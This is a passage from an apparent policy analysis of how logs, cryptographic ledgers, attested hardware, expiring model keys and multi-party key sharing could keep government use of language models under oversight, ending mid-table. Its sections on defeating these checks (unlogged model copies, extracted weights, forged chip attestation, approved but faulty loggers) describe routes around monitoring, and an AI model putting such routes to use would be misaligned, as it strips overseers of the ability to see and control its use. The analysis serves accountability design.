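Auditors can also compare two incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from both, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one log has 80 actions, another has 60, and 48 appear in both. The second log contains 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60 percent. If it contains 60 percent of all actions, there were about 100. The two logs together contain 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

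The estimate fails if the same cause hides an action from both logs, as when an administrator turns both off for one job. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, the range estimated from two ordinary software logs included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. The results depended on a record of what the agent left behind when it finished. For the protest profiles, that record could be the agency's own files. An inspector who found 5,000 profiles in a database and log entries for 300 would know the log was incomplete.

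Public ledgers can work well when some system rejects unrecorded items. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and browsers such as Chrome reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that a public ledger has recorded it, so an unrecorded certificate is of little use. A language model on a classified network, however, will normally answer a prompt whether or not anyone logs it.

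### Secret laws, public checks and a named violator

Three related designs address problems that AUDIT leaves open. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) covers cases where the rule is secret too. An agency could prove that its secret records comply with a secret rule, and it could not back-date either. This would be useful for purchased data, where the government's legal reasoning is still unpublished. If the agency's lawyers had to commit to their memo cryptographically, they could not write a more convenient one after a scandal and pass it off as the original. But the public would learn only that analysts had followed the memo, which might misread the law.

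*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes VAMS, a system that would let people check requests for data about themselves. It was designed partly for British police requests for phone records, which at the time needed no prior outside approval. The police would record each request on a ledger, encrypted so that only the auditor and the person concerned could read it. That person would find the request by searching with identifiers that the police and the phone company use for them. An intelligence agency would object to alerting its targets, and a protester profiled from purchased data would have no such identifiers.

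VAMS also lets the public check the auditor's statistics. The auditor turns each record into three separate slips. For an urgent request, two slips read "urgent" and one reads "not urgent". For any other request, one reads "urgent" and two read "not urgent". If 30 of 100 requests are urgent, 130 of the 300 slips read "urgent". Anyone can count these and subtract 100, the number of requests, to get 30, but a single slip does not reveal whether a request was urgent. The method becomes less accurate for questions that combine several facts. Hicks and colleagues built two prototypes, which handled 40 and 102 requests per second. The slower one could have recorded a year of British requests, about 750,000, in just over five hours.

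Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2019) doubted in *SAMPL* that companies would report an agency, since they might fear retribution. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes that fear look reasonable. Companies may also help agencies too readily. The paper cites a Justice Department inspector general's report that the FBI took "sneak peeks" at phone companies' records without legal process.

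SAMPL therefore routes every request and answer between the agency and the company through an "enforcer", such as an inspector general's office. The enforcer compares the dates and the account with the judge's order, but it sees only a pseudonym and encrypted messages. If the agency requests or the company supplies too much, the enforcer blocks the transfer and can publicly name the one responsible. In tests with 30 people under surveillance for 50 days, the main checks took just under ten seconds.

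Panwar and colleagues also argue that AUDIT's proofs show only that an agency knows what is in the order, not that it complies with it. This criticism is partly unfair, because AUDIT can prove that the request names the approved account. However, SAMPL checks the data itself, which AUDIT's prototype could not do. SAMPL also requires an honest enforcer and assumes that the agency and company never deal directly.

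SAMPL can also handle national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records without going to a judge. The enforcer could check that the FBI is not using a letter to request the content of messages, but not whether the investigation really concerns national security. A reviewer of AI use would have the same difficulty checking an agency's stated reason for profiling protesters.

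### What an agency would commit to for each prompt

For AI use, the secret document would be the log entry for each prompt. The agency would publish a commitment to the whole entry, plus separate commitments to the facts it has to prove.

| Committed fact | What the agency could prove publicly | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Authority number | It is on a list that a court has approved | Whether the job fits that authority |
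| Number of people identified | It is below a cap | Whether the software counted correctly |
| Hash of the model's weights | It matches the version that the supplier delivered | Whether that model produced the answer |
| Prompt, answer and data sources | The record existed on a certain date and has not changed | What it contains, until someone opens it |

AUDIT's existing proofs could handle the authority number with small changes, because they can already show that a secret value appears in a set of 1,000. The cap needs a proof that one number is smaller than another. Frankle and colleagues list such a proof as a useful extension but did not build it.

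An agency could avoid a 20-person cap on each prompt by splitting the job across several prompts, and every proof would still be valid. The cap must therefore apply to the total number of people profiled under the same authority. Some types of commitment let anyone combine a commitment to 3 and a commitment to 5 into a commitment to 8. The agency could then prove that the total is at most 20 without revealing the separate counts. It would need 250 authorities to profile 5,000 people, and the court would notice that many applications.

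AUDIT is too slow for the agency to make a separate proof for every action. If a job takes 20,000 actions and each proof takes three seconds, one machine would need almost 17 hours. Instead, the agency could make one proof per job and combine the entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. With 1,024 entries, an auditor needs only ten other hashes to confirm that an entry is included.

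The agency could publish that single code every hour, however much work it had done. This would prevent foreign spies from counting its prompts, and outsiders would notice if the codes stopped. But outsiders could not tell an hour with little work from an hour in which somebody had bypassed the log.

Someone outside the agency must also hold the opening keys. If only the agency has them, it can lose or destroy them, and the commitments will prove only that records once existed. The agency should send the entry and its random string to a court as soon as it posts the commitment. The court's computer can immediately check that they match, which prevents the agency from committing to one version and giving the court another. The court would then hold very sensitive files, and anyone who stole them could learn whom the agency is watching. Splitting the key among several institutions would reduce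 this risk.

### Verifiable logs for AI in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have built several of the necessary parts, mainly for companies that rent out models. A customer who pays for an expensive model may want proof that the company didn't secretly use a cheaper one.

A full cryptographic proof of a model's computation would settle this, but it is very slow. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the running time of one such method at 1,000 to 10,000 times normal. An answer that normally takes ten seconds would take roughly 3 to 28 hours.

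Methods that need less computation prove less or check only a sample. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) added less than 1 percent to LLaMA2's running time with a commitment that fails if someone tampers with the computation. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the company publishes a hash of its model and commits to a record of how the model produced each answer, about one kilobyte per token (a word or part of a word). An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, gets an answer, then reveals who they are and demands a full proof for that answer.

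An inspector with a clearance and an ordinary account could do the same on a classified network. This would show whether the agency had replaced or retrained the supplier's model, but it would not show what the analysts had asked, because the test would use only the inspector's own prompts.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) is closer to a log of use. It proposes one Merkle tree for everything that goes into and out of a model, and another for every version of the model, in order to catch a thief who smuggles the weights out inside ordinary answers. The design assumes that the data centre logs every message, which a hostile agency would avoid. The audit-trail prototype with the SHA-256 chain does not keep its entries secret, so it would need encryption before an intelligence agency could use it.

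*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) addresses log failure with a "fail-closed" design, in which the software that decides whether an AI agent may act permits an action only if it can record the decision. Many existing tools keep running when logging fails. One holds its records in memory and drops the oldest when space runs out, and another lets the agent continue if it cannot reach the log. This makes sense for a business that wants its service to stay up, but an administrator could disconnect the log so that the agent acts without a record.

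A draft technical standard, the Agent Audit Trail, requires a record before any high-risk action, and its latest version adds signed statements that a log is complete. An official who signed a false statement would be responsible for it, but the signature would not reveal that the statement was false.

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and companies to keep these logs for at least six months. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

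### Whether anyone uses such a system

No court or agency appears to have adopted AUDIT or the three related designs, although SAMPL has a patent. In 2018, MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* reported that the team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges. Judge Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea. In 2024, *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* still described such cryptographic designs as new ideas that Congress might write into law.

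The main obstacle is probably persuading agencies and judges to use the system, since the prototypes were fast enough for national use. Agencies would gain little and have to accept new limits, and judges would have to change how they work. Hicks and colleagues suggest that Britain's surveillance watchdog could require such a system under its existing power to demand help with audits. Frankle and colleagues also propose theirs for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which has said it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders. That court could try the system on FBI searches, which are already logged, before anyone applied it to AI.

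### How a government could defeat the ledger

The easiest way to avoid the ledger is to run the model where nothing records its use. An administrator who controls the machines could start a second copy without the logging software and use it for the protest profiles. The public ledger would keep growing with correct entries from the first copy. *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* (Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier ledger designs for this weakness, because they do not force anyone to leave a record before getting the data. In the paper's own system, a committee holds a key split among its members and helps decrypt a person's data only after a warrant is on the ledger. The paper describes the system as a proof of concept that is not yet efficient enough for practical use.

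Pressure on the supplier matters less because the supplier does not keep the ledger. The government could still order the supplier to deliver a model without logging software, or buy such a model from a competitor. A rule requiring logging for every model on the network would prevent the purchase from a competitor, if it were enforced.

Secrecy helps the government less against AUDIT than against the other safeguards, because the public can check commitments and proofs without a clearance. In 2026 the administration refused to publish the surveillance court's March opinion on FBI searches. If the court had posted a commitment to the opinion, the public still could not have read it, but could later confirm that a released copy was the original. The government could respond by classifying the ledger too, but it would have to do so openly if the ledger had been public before.

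Changing the rules is even easier, especially if only a presidential policy requires the ledger. Officials could leave the ledger running and raise the cap. An agency that profiled 4,812 protesters could then publish a valid proof that it had stayed within a limit of 5,000.

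## Attested hardware: making a model run only with its logging on

A public ledger cannot reveal prompts that an agency sends to a second copy of a model running without logging software. That copy would be useless if the hardware unlocked the model only for an approved software package that included the log. Apple has used a similar principle since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that handles iPhone requests when they need a larger AI model than the phone can hold. The phone sends a request only after checking that the server's software is on a public list.

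The list is an append-only ledger containing a hash of every software release. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company also publishes the software itself so that outside researchers can look for flaws or hidden copying. The servers have no remote login for administrators and delete each request after answering it. If an Apple employee installed a version that secretly kept users' requests, phones would stop sending data to that server unless Apple also put that version on the public list.

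### How a server proves what it is running

The phone relies on attestation, a signed statement from a chip saying exactly which software it is running. A typical check has six steps:

1. The chipmaker builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the server starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software as it loads.
3. The checker sends the server a new random number.
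4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number together.
5. The checker confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the hashes are on the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the checker sends its data in a form that only this server can decrypt.

Without the random number, an administrator could save a good answer, load different software, and then send the saved answer. The server also needs a protected area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, that its administrators cannot read. Otherwise they could wait for the check to finish and then copy the data.

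Attestation identifies software but does not show that it works properly. A logging program that skips half the prompts can be attested just as well as one that records them all, so somebody has to read the code and confirm that the program on the server was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a build process that gives identical results every time, so that each party can build the program and compare copies.

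### When the user is the government

Apple's phones protect the person asking the question. On a classified network, that person is the analyst who wants profiles of several thousand likely protesters. The analyst's terminal belongs to the agency, which can set it to accept any server. The protesters take no part in the exchange, so they have no device that could refuse to send their data, and someone outside the agency has to check the server for them.

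Apple's system also deletes the evidence an overseer would need. If an agency copied it exactly, no one could find out later what the analysts had asked. Commercial systems for businesses have a similar problem. *Operations and Failure Handling*, guidance from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes software that does not record prompts and answers by default. The operator decides whether to collect any records it does produce.

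The check is better placed on the model's weights. Suppliers want to install models on customers' machines without letting the customers copy them, so NVIDIA has published a design in which the weights arrive encrypted. The customer's machine gets the key only after it attests that it is running the approved software. This protects the supplier's property, but it could also enforce logging if the approved software included the logging code.

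### A model key that depends on the log

For a government model, the overseer and the agency would first agree on a package containing the program that runs the model and the program that logs its use. The logger would send each entry to a machine the overseer controls, and the program running the model would withhold the answer until that machine returned a receipt. The overseer could store the entries in a ledger like AUDIT.

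A separate key service would release the model key only to chips that attest that they are running this package, for 24 hours at a time. The agency must not administer this service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over a cloud account could gain access to a model's key by editing a policy, and an agency administrator would already have the permissions to do so. If the supplier ran the service, it would have the "kill switch" that Anthropic denied having. The key could also be split among several holders, as in *EigenAI* (2026), where each holder releases its share only to an attested machine.

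The approved software has to erase the key and shut itself down when the time limit expires, because nobody can take a key back from a machine that already has it. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, disabling a key stops the model from starting again, but the test does not cover a model that is already running. The operator could set back the server's clock, so the software should get the time from the key service in a signed message.

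On a normal day, the server starts at 6 a.m., attests, and receives a key that lasts 24 hours. An analyst asks about a foreign arms shipment. The logger records the prompt, gets a receipt, and lets the model answer. Before the key expires, the server attests again and gets a new one. The overseer can see from each renewal that the approved logger is still installed, so an administrator could not switch it off for a month without the overseer noticing. If the analyst asks for the protest profiles, the model may still produce them, but the overseer will have a record.

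If an administrator removes the logger and restarts the server, the hashes no longer match, so the key service does not release the key and the weights stay encrypted. NVIDIA's tests require the same result for any unapproved software. If the administrator instead unplugs the connection to the overseer's machine, the server would still attest correctly, but the model would stop answering because no receipts arrived.

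Finally, suppose the overseer finds the protest profiles in the log, asks for their legal basis, gets no answer, and declines to renew the key. At 6 a.m. the software erases the old key and shuts down. The agency still has the profiles, which an analyst may already have copied elsewhere, but it cannot use this model for the next job.

Apple lets anyone inspect its software, which an intelligence agency would not do. *Attestable Audit* (2026) offers a partial substitute. An auditor's program tests secret weights inside an attested machine and issues a certificate linking the result to a hash of those weights. An overseer could measure how often a model refuses to profile protesters, then release keys only to a machine running the tested version. If the agency retrained the model to refuse less often, the hash would change and the machine would no longer qualify for the keys.

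### Chips that enforce rules on any model

Controlling the key to one model does not restrict other models on the agency's machines. Researchers have proposed chips that enforce rules on any model they run. The researchers mostly want to limit the training of dangerous models by companies or rival states, but some of the same mechanisms could require logging.

In offline licensing, a chip needs a signed licence that covers a limited amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that each licence would name one chip and carry a rising serial number, so that nobody could use it twice or on another chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a version that slows a chip to 1 percent of its normal performance when the licence expires. Another version spreads 10,000 small locks across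 the chip. Each lock needs up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more adaptable system called flexHEG. It puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to check how the chip is used and optionally to enforce rules that can change over time. One rule might allow a language model to run only alongside an approved logger. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough to verify past use, but restricting future use requires one that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get around the rules.

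O'Gara and colleagues worry that a government that can see and restrict what AI chips do could use that power to watch the public or suppress legitimate work. They cite the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in the 1990s with a back door that let government agencies listen to voice messages. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. To prevent one government from taking control, they suggest that chips reject any change to the rules unless several countries approve it.

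A government is also likely to exempt itself. O'Gara and colleagues say that the mechanisms would presumably have to cover military chips too, but that militaries would fear leaks. The protest job would run on chips in sensitive military data centres, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that states may refuse even to have those chips counted.

Key release is much closer to practical use than chips that enforce rules. The first two rows below describe NVIDIA's products, and the others give Ansari's ratings from April 2026.

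| Mechanism | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model key after attestation | Available, with a first general release of NVIDIA's open-source reference design in May |
| Protecting a model that runs across a whole rack of chips | Offered on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems |
| Inspecting data centres in person | Usable now |
| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
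| Chips with expiring licences or off-switches | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Requiring several parties to approve a training run | Speculative, with no prototype |

The release date comes from NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* and the rack-scale claim from NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, which is marketing material. But France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises that this kind of protection is not enough to secure a whole system, and that mature software linking attestation to key release is still lacking.

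New chips would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, so a project started now would finish in the early to mid-2030s. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with few or none of these controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such chips to pause AI training but concedes that the hardware changes are not ready.

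### The operator owns the building

Attestation works best against people who can reach a server only through its software. An agency that runs a model on its own machines also has physical access to them, because it controls who enters the building. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack and a dishonest administrator of the key service among the threats its design does not protect against.

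Apple plans for attackers with physical access to its servers. It photographs server components in high resolution before sealing each machine, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer watch the checks when servers arrive. Apple (2026) published a standard type of audit report on how it prepares the servers. Apple also routes requests so that someone who breaks into one server cannot choose whose data passes through it.

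That last protection would not help here, because the agency already has the analysts' prompts and would want the decrypted weights from the hardware. If it extracted them from one machine, it could run that model anywhere, without a key or a log, for as long as it liked. The overseer could not reverse this, but the agency would have to repeat the attack to get the next model.

The risk of tampering depends on how much the agency minds being caught. A rogue employee acting alone probably could not defeat the hardware. An agency that wants to hide what it is doing might have the skill, but seals and surprise inspections could expose the attempt. Ansari argues that inspectors should be able to detect tampering even if they cannot prevent it, as in international nuclear inspections. This standard gives little protection against leaders who do not care about being discovered or who can keep inspectors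 out.

### The chipmaker's signature

Every attestation also depends on the chipmaker. Anyone who controls the key that certifies genuine chips could certify a fake one, which could falsely attest that it runs the approved package while handing the model key to the agency. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) raised a related concern that Apple's users get only limited guarantees because the company "effectively owns the attestation keys". A government may be able to compel a chipmaker to certify such a chip, and the Pentagon has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

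Apple has since made its system harder to fake. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company began using NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres in 2026. Apple keeps a ledger of every machine in that fleet and, for the most sensitive components, requires attestation that relies on at least two independent vendors. An overseer could likewise register each of the agency's chips on delivery, so that a fake chip certified later would not be on the list.

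Two vendors are less independent when the government is the adversary. Apple's partners are NVIDIA, Intel and Google, all American companies that the U.S. government could pressure at the same time. Adding a foreign vendor would help, but an American intelligence agency is unlikely to trust one with its secrets. The overseer should at least do its own check of the attestation evidence, because the process in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* can pass that evidence to services run by NVIDIA or Intel.

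### Keys that expire during a war

A commander has good reason to distrust a tool that stops working when a key expires. If an enemy attacked the key service or cut the cable to it, or an overseer made a mistake, the model might shut down in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit's judges raised a similar worry about Claude's predictability, but the worry is stronger here because the model is designed to shut down.

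Keys that last longer reduce the danger but also weaken the overseer. The first row below assumes that the server renews its key every 12 hours, and the other two assume that it renews its key daily.

| How long each key lasts | Outage the model can always survive | Longest use after the overseer refuses renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | 29 days | 30 days |

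The agency can use different settings for different units. A field unit could have a 30-day key, while an office that analyses purchased data about Americans could have a 24-hour one. Backup key servers in several places would also make an outage less likely.

For emergencies, the approved package could include a mode that keeps the model running for 72 hours after its key expires. The logger would store numbered entries on the machine, and the overseer would release the next key only after receiving all of them. A commander could then act immediately and explain afterward. NVIDIA's emergency procedure lets operators restart or replace a failed system but never gives them an unencrypted key. If they change the software, they must get the new version approved before the key service will unlock the model again.

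Emergencies could become routine. Without a limit, an agency could cover a whole year by declaring about 122 consecutive emergencies of 72 hours each. A limit of four a year without outside approval would allow 12 days of such use. The analyst could still run the protest job on one of those days, but the overseer would receive the log entries afterwards unless the agency gave up the model or broke into the hardware.

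Some military users may need a model that keeps running whatever the overseer decides. For them, the package could keep the log but have no expiry date. The overseer could then no longer halt the work, and it might never see the log entries if the agency permanently cut the connection. That risk may be acceptable for a missile defence crew, but an agency profiling protesters can usually wait for a key.

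### Ways to get the model without the key

The government's most direct way around the lock is to order the supplier to hand over the unencrypted weights, since the supplier normally keeps a copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to train especially dangerous models inside protected hardware, so that even the supplier never has the weights in readable form. A supplier that used this method would have no readable copy to hand over, but the government could still order it to train another model.

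Replacing the supplier is easier. Another company might deliver its model without encryption, or the agency could run a model with public weights on ordinary servers. Even if a law required attested logging for every model on a classified network, inspectors would still have to look for undeclared machines.

Attestation is strongest against an administrator who changes the software, because the changed version doesn't get the key it needs to run the model. It also makes secrecy less useful to the agency, because the overseer could publish the hash of the approved package and the number of emergency uses without revealing any prompts. The public would notice if these reports stopped.

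But if the government controlled the list of approved packages, it could add one whose logger doesn't record purchased data. Every server running that package would still attest correctly and have its keys renewed each morning, but the protest profiles would never appear in the log.

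## Britain's double lock and shared keys: approval by more than one party

A government would find it harder to secretly add a faulty logger to the list of approved software if several institutions had to agree to every change. Since 2018 Britain has had a legal rule of this kind, called the double lock, for its most intrusive surveillance. Before an agency may intercept somebody's calls, a minister must approve the warrant and a senior judge must approve the minister's decision. Cryptographers have designed systems that enforce such a rule in software by splitting the key so that no single institution can unlock the data.

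### Two approvals for one warrant

Suppose MI5, Britain's domestic security service, wants to intercept a suspect's calls. It applies to the Home Secretary, who decides whether the warrant is necessary for a purpose such as national security, and whether the intrusion is proportionate to what MI5 hopes to learn. The papers then go to a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge who works at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). According to IPCO's *Authorisations*, nobody can issue the warrant without the commissioner's approval, except in an emergency. For some police warrants, a chief officer makes the first decision instead of a minister.

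Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide.

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also gives the commissioners some independence. The prime minister appoints them, but only if the Lord Chancellor, who is a minister, and Britain's most senior judges jointly recommend them. Removing a commissioner early normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. But their terms last only three years and are renewable, so a commissioner who wants to stay has a reason not to annoy the government.

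The double lock also covers many bulk personal datasets, which are large collections of records mostly about people of no interest to the agencies. An American agency can buy phone locations from a broker without asking a judge, but a British intelligence agency would generally need a warrant to keep and examine them. The rules loosened in 2024 for data with a "low or no" expectation of privacy, and a commissioner can now approve a whole category of such datasets at once. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that the office objected to how the agencies had defined some draft categories and warned that using data to build machine-learning models may increase the privacy concern.

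In an emergency, such as an immediate threat to life, an agency can start with the first approval alone. A commissioner must then decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue, so a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter can run for a week without a judge's approval. If the commissioner refuses, the agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the commissioner can order it to destroy the material. But the refusal does not make the earlier interception unlawful. In 2024, agencies used the urgent procedure for 264 of 3,058 interception warrants (9%) and 565 of 3,028 warrants to hack particular devices (19%).

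### What ten refusals show

| Type of warrant, 2024 | Considered by a commissioner | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting particular targets | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking particular targets | 3,036 | 8 |
| Examining particular people's data within bulk collections | 209 | 0 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and collection of communications records | 80 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Total | 6,543 | 10 |

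Commissioners refused about one warrant in 650. They also refused three requests to keep confidential legal material, and in 93 cases they asked for more information before deciding. Even if they had refused all 93, they would have turned down fewer than 2 percent of requests.

IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) attributes the similarly low number for 2023 to careful applications and rigorous review. This is plausible, because an agency's lawyers will drop a weak application if they expect a judge to reject it. But in 2016, before judges had any role, ministers issued 3,007 interception warrants and refused five applications, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. The commissioner who then inspected the system also said the low number reflected careful consideration. The refusal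 rate therefore seems to have stayed under 0.2 percent after judges were added, although the comparison is loose because the 2024 figures leave out applications that ministers rejected first.

Critics also object to the legal test. Commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, under which a court traditionally asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, rather than making the decision itself. Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, in a separate opinion in the same European Court of Human Rights case, wrote that a judge who can overrule a minister only for acting unreasonably does not provide "truly judicial authorisation". His criticism may not fully apply to the 2016 Act, which was not before the court and also requires commissioners to take enough care over privacy.

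The refusal rate cannot settle the dispute. Commissioners would refuse 0.15 percent of applications if 0.2 percent deserved refusal and they caught three-quarters of those, or if 5 percent deserved refusal and they caught only 3 percent of those. Inspectors could find out which is closer to the truth by submitting test applications with deliberate flaws, much as airports test their screeners with fake weapons.

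### MI5's false assurances

A careful judge can still approve an unlawful warrant if the application is misleading. By May 2016, MI5 knew of a very high risk that it was breaking the rules on reviewing and deleting personal data. In the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023), MI5 accepted that it should have told the Commissioner in 2016. It told him on February 21, 2019, several months after the double lock took effect.

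Meanwhile, MI5 had briefed the commissioners on how it handled data. IPCO's *IPCs decision 5 April 2019* (2019) concludes that it is "impossible sensibly to reconcile" those briefings with what MI5 knew. The tribunal found that MI5 and successive Home Secretaries had acted unlawfully over several years, according to Brick Court Chambers (2023), a group of barristers. But the tribunal refused to quash the warrants or make MI5 delete the data, Euronews (2023) reports, and it dismissed a wider challenge to the law's safeguards. The Home Secretary called the failings "historic" and said MI5 had kept only a small part of the material for too long.

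The minister and the judge had both relied on MI5's description of its own systems. A second approver adds much less protection when both get their facts from the agency that wants the warrant.

The Commissioner has had trouble getting accurate information since then. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show him certain documents, which the government released only in September 2024. In a later case about an MI5 agent known as X, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal quoted a High Court finding that the Commissioner was among those misled about what MI5 had told a journalist.

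### A key in five parts

Interception equipment can work without a warrant. A threshold scheme makes approval a technical requirement. It splits a key among several holders, and a set number of them must cooperate to use it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, unlocking the data takes at least three holders, who can be any of the five.

The best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. Suppose the secret key is 42. A program picks two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and gives holder number *x* the value 42 + 5*x* + 3*x*². The five shares are 50, 64, 84, 110 and 142.

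Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by multiplying the first share by three, subtracting three times the second and adding the third: 150 − 192 + 84 = 42. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders can't, because infinitely many parabolas pass through their two points, each giving a different key. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a huge prime number, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

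Anyone who combines three shares has the whole key and can use it again without asking the holders. With threshold decryption, each holder instead processes the encrypted file with their own share and sends back only the result. Three results decrypt that file, and nobody ever has the whole key.

### Finding one phone among 150,000

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) applies shared control to a real FBI search. To find a group of bank robbers known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI collected records of about 150,000 phone users who had been near three banks when they were robbed. Only one phone had been near all three banks, and its owner was one of the robbers, but the FBI had also obtained the numbers of everyone else in the records.

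In the paper's protocol, several agencies run the search together on encrypted numbers:

1. A repository stores each phone number under layers of encryption, one for each agency. The encryption includes random values, so the same number looks different in every list.
2. Each agency in turn removes its own layer and adds a temporary layer of a second kind. It cannot read the numbers, because the other agencies' layers are still there.
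3. Once every agency has done this, the same phone number has the same code in every list. The agencies can count the codes that appear in all the lists without knowing whose they are.
4. If the count is reasonable, each agency removes its temporary layer from the matching codes, which reveals those numbers and no others. If the count is too high, any one agency can delete its temporary key and block the result.

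The second kind of encryption raises a number to a secret power and takes the remainder after division by a prime, so the layers can come off in any order. With the prime 23 and the secret powers 3 and 7, for example, 5 becomes 14 whichever agency encrypts it first.

Segal and colleagues tested the protocol with three servers standing in for three agencies, each holding 50,000 encrypted records. The protocol took 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 minutes for an earlier version. They suggest three agencies to match the three branches of government. All three must cooperate, which is stricter than requiring 3 of 5. The protocol assumes that the agencies follow its steps and do not all collude. If all three colluded, the public would be no better protected than it is now.

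Suppose an agency asked for every phone present at three large protests. The count might be several thousand, and a participating court could delete its key before anyone saw a name. But if the agency asked about three vigils that the same ten people attended, the count would be too small to alarm the court. The protocol also wouldn't help if the agency had bought the same records from a broker in readable form.

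In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford consider it reasonable to doubt that agencies would ever accept such a system. They also discuss the objection that a compliant court could set the limit high enough to let the agencies decrypt everything. They reply that surveillance already works this way and that voters and courts can demand changes.

The protocol performs one fixed calculation on encrypted records, but an analyst can ask a language model almost anything, and in practice the model has to read the records unencrypted. Shared approval of AI use would therefore have to control each job the model runs.

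### Holders who obey the same person

Suppose an agency asks five holders to approve a forbidden job, and each would wrongly agree with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three agree is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12 percent. The chance is 0.64 percent for exactly four and 0.03 percent for all five, so the chance that at least three agree is about 5.8 percent.

A higher threshold lowers this risk but can delay legitimate work. The last column below assumes that each holder is unreachable 10 percent of the time and approves every legitimate request when reachable.

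| Holders who must agree | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that a legitimate request succeeds at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |

These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If one authority can command all five and would order the abuse with probability 0.2, the chance is 20 percent, the same as with a single holder. The next table shows what happens in a 3-of-5 scheme when a president can command only some holders and each of the others still agrees wrongly with probability 0.2.

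| Holders under the president's command | President orders the abuse with probability 0.2 | President is certain to order it |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 5.8% | 5.8% with none, 18.1% with one |
| Two | 10.4% | 48.8% |
| Three or more | 20% | 100% |

A false briefing can have the same effect as a command, because it may persuade all five key holders at once. MI5's assurances misled ministers and judges in this way.

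The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons has the same limit. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A single deranged or bribed officer therefore cannot launch a missile. But both officers are there to carry out the president's orders, and the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for this duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force forced him out.

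An officer may still refuse an order that seems plainly illegal, so the rule offers some protection against a president. But the military selects and trains launch officers to obey valid orders. Similarly, requiring two analysts to approve a search would stop one of them from looking up a former spouse, but it would do little to stop an agency head who tells both to profile several thousand likely protesters.

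### Which uses of a model need several approvals

Most prompts should need no outside approval, because key holders who received thousands of requests a day would stop reading them. Three kinds of action are rare and serious enough to justify outside approval. The people and delays below are one possible arrangement, using the 20-person limit from the sample refusal rule.

| Action | Approval | Normal delay | In an emergency |
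|---|---|---|---|
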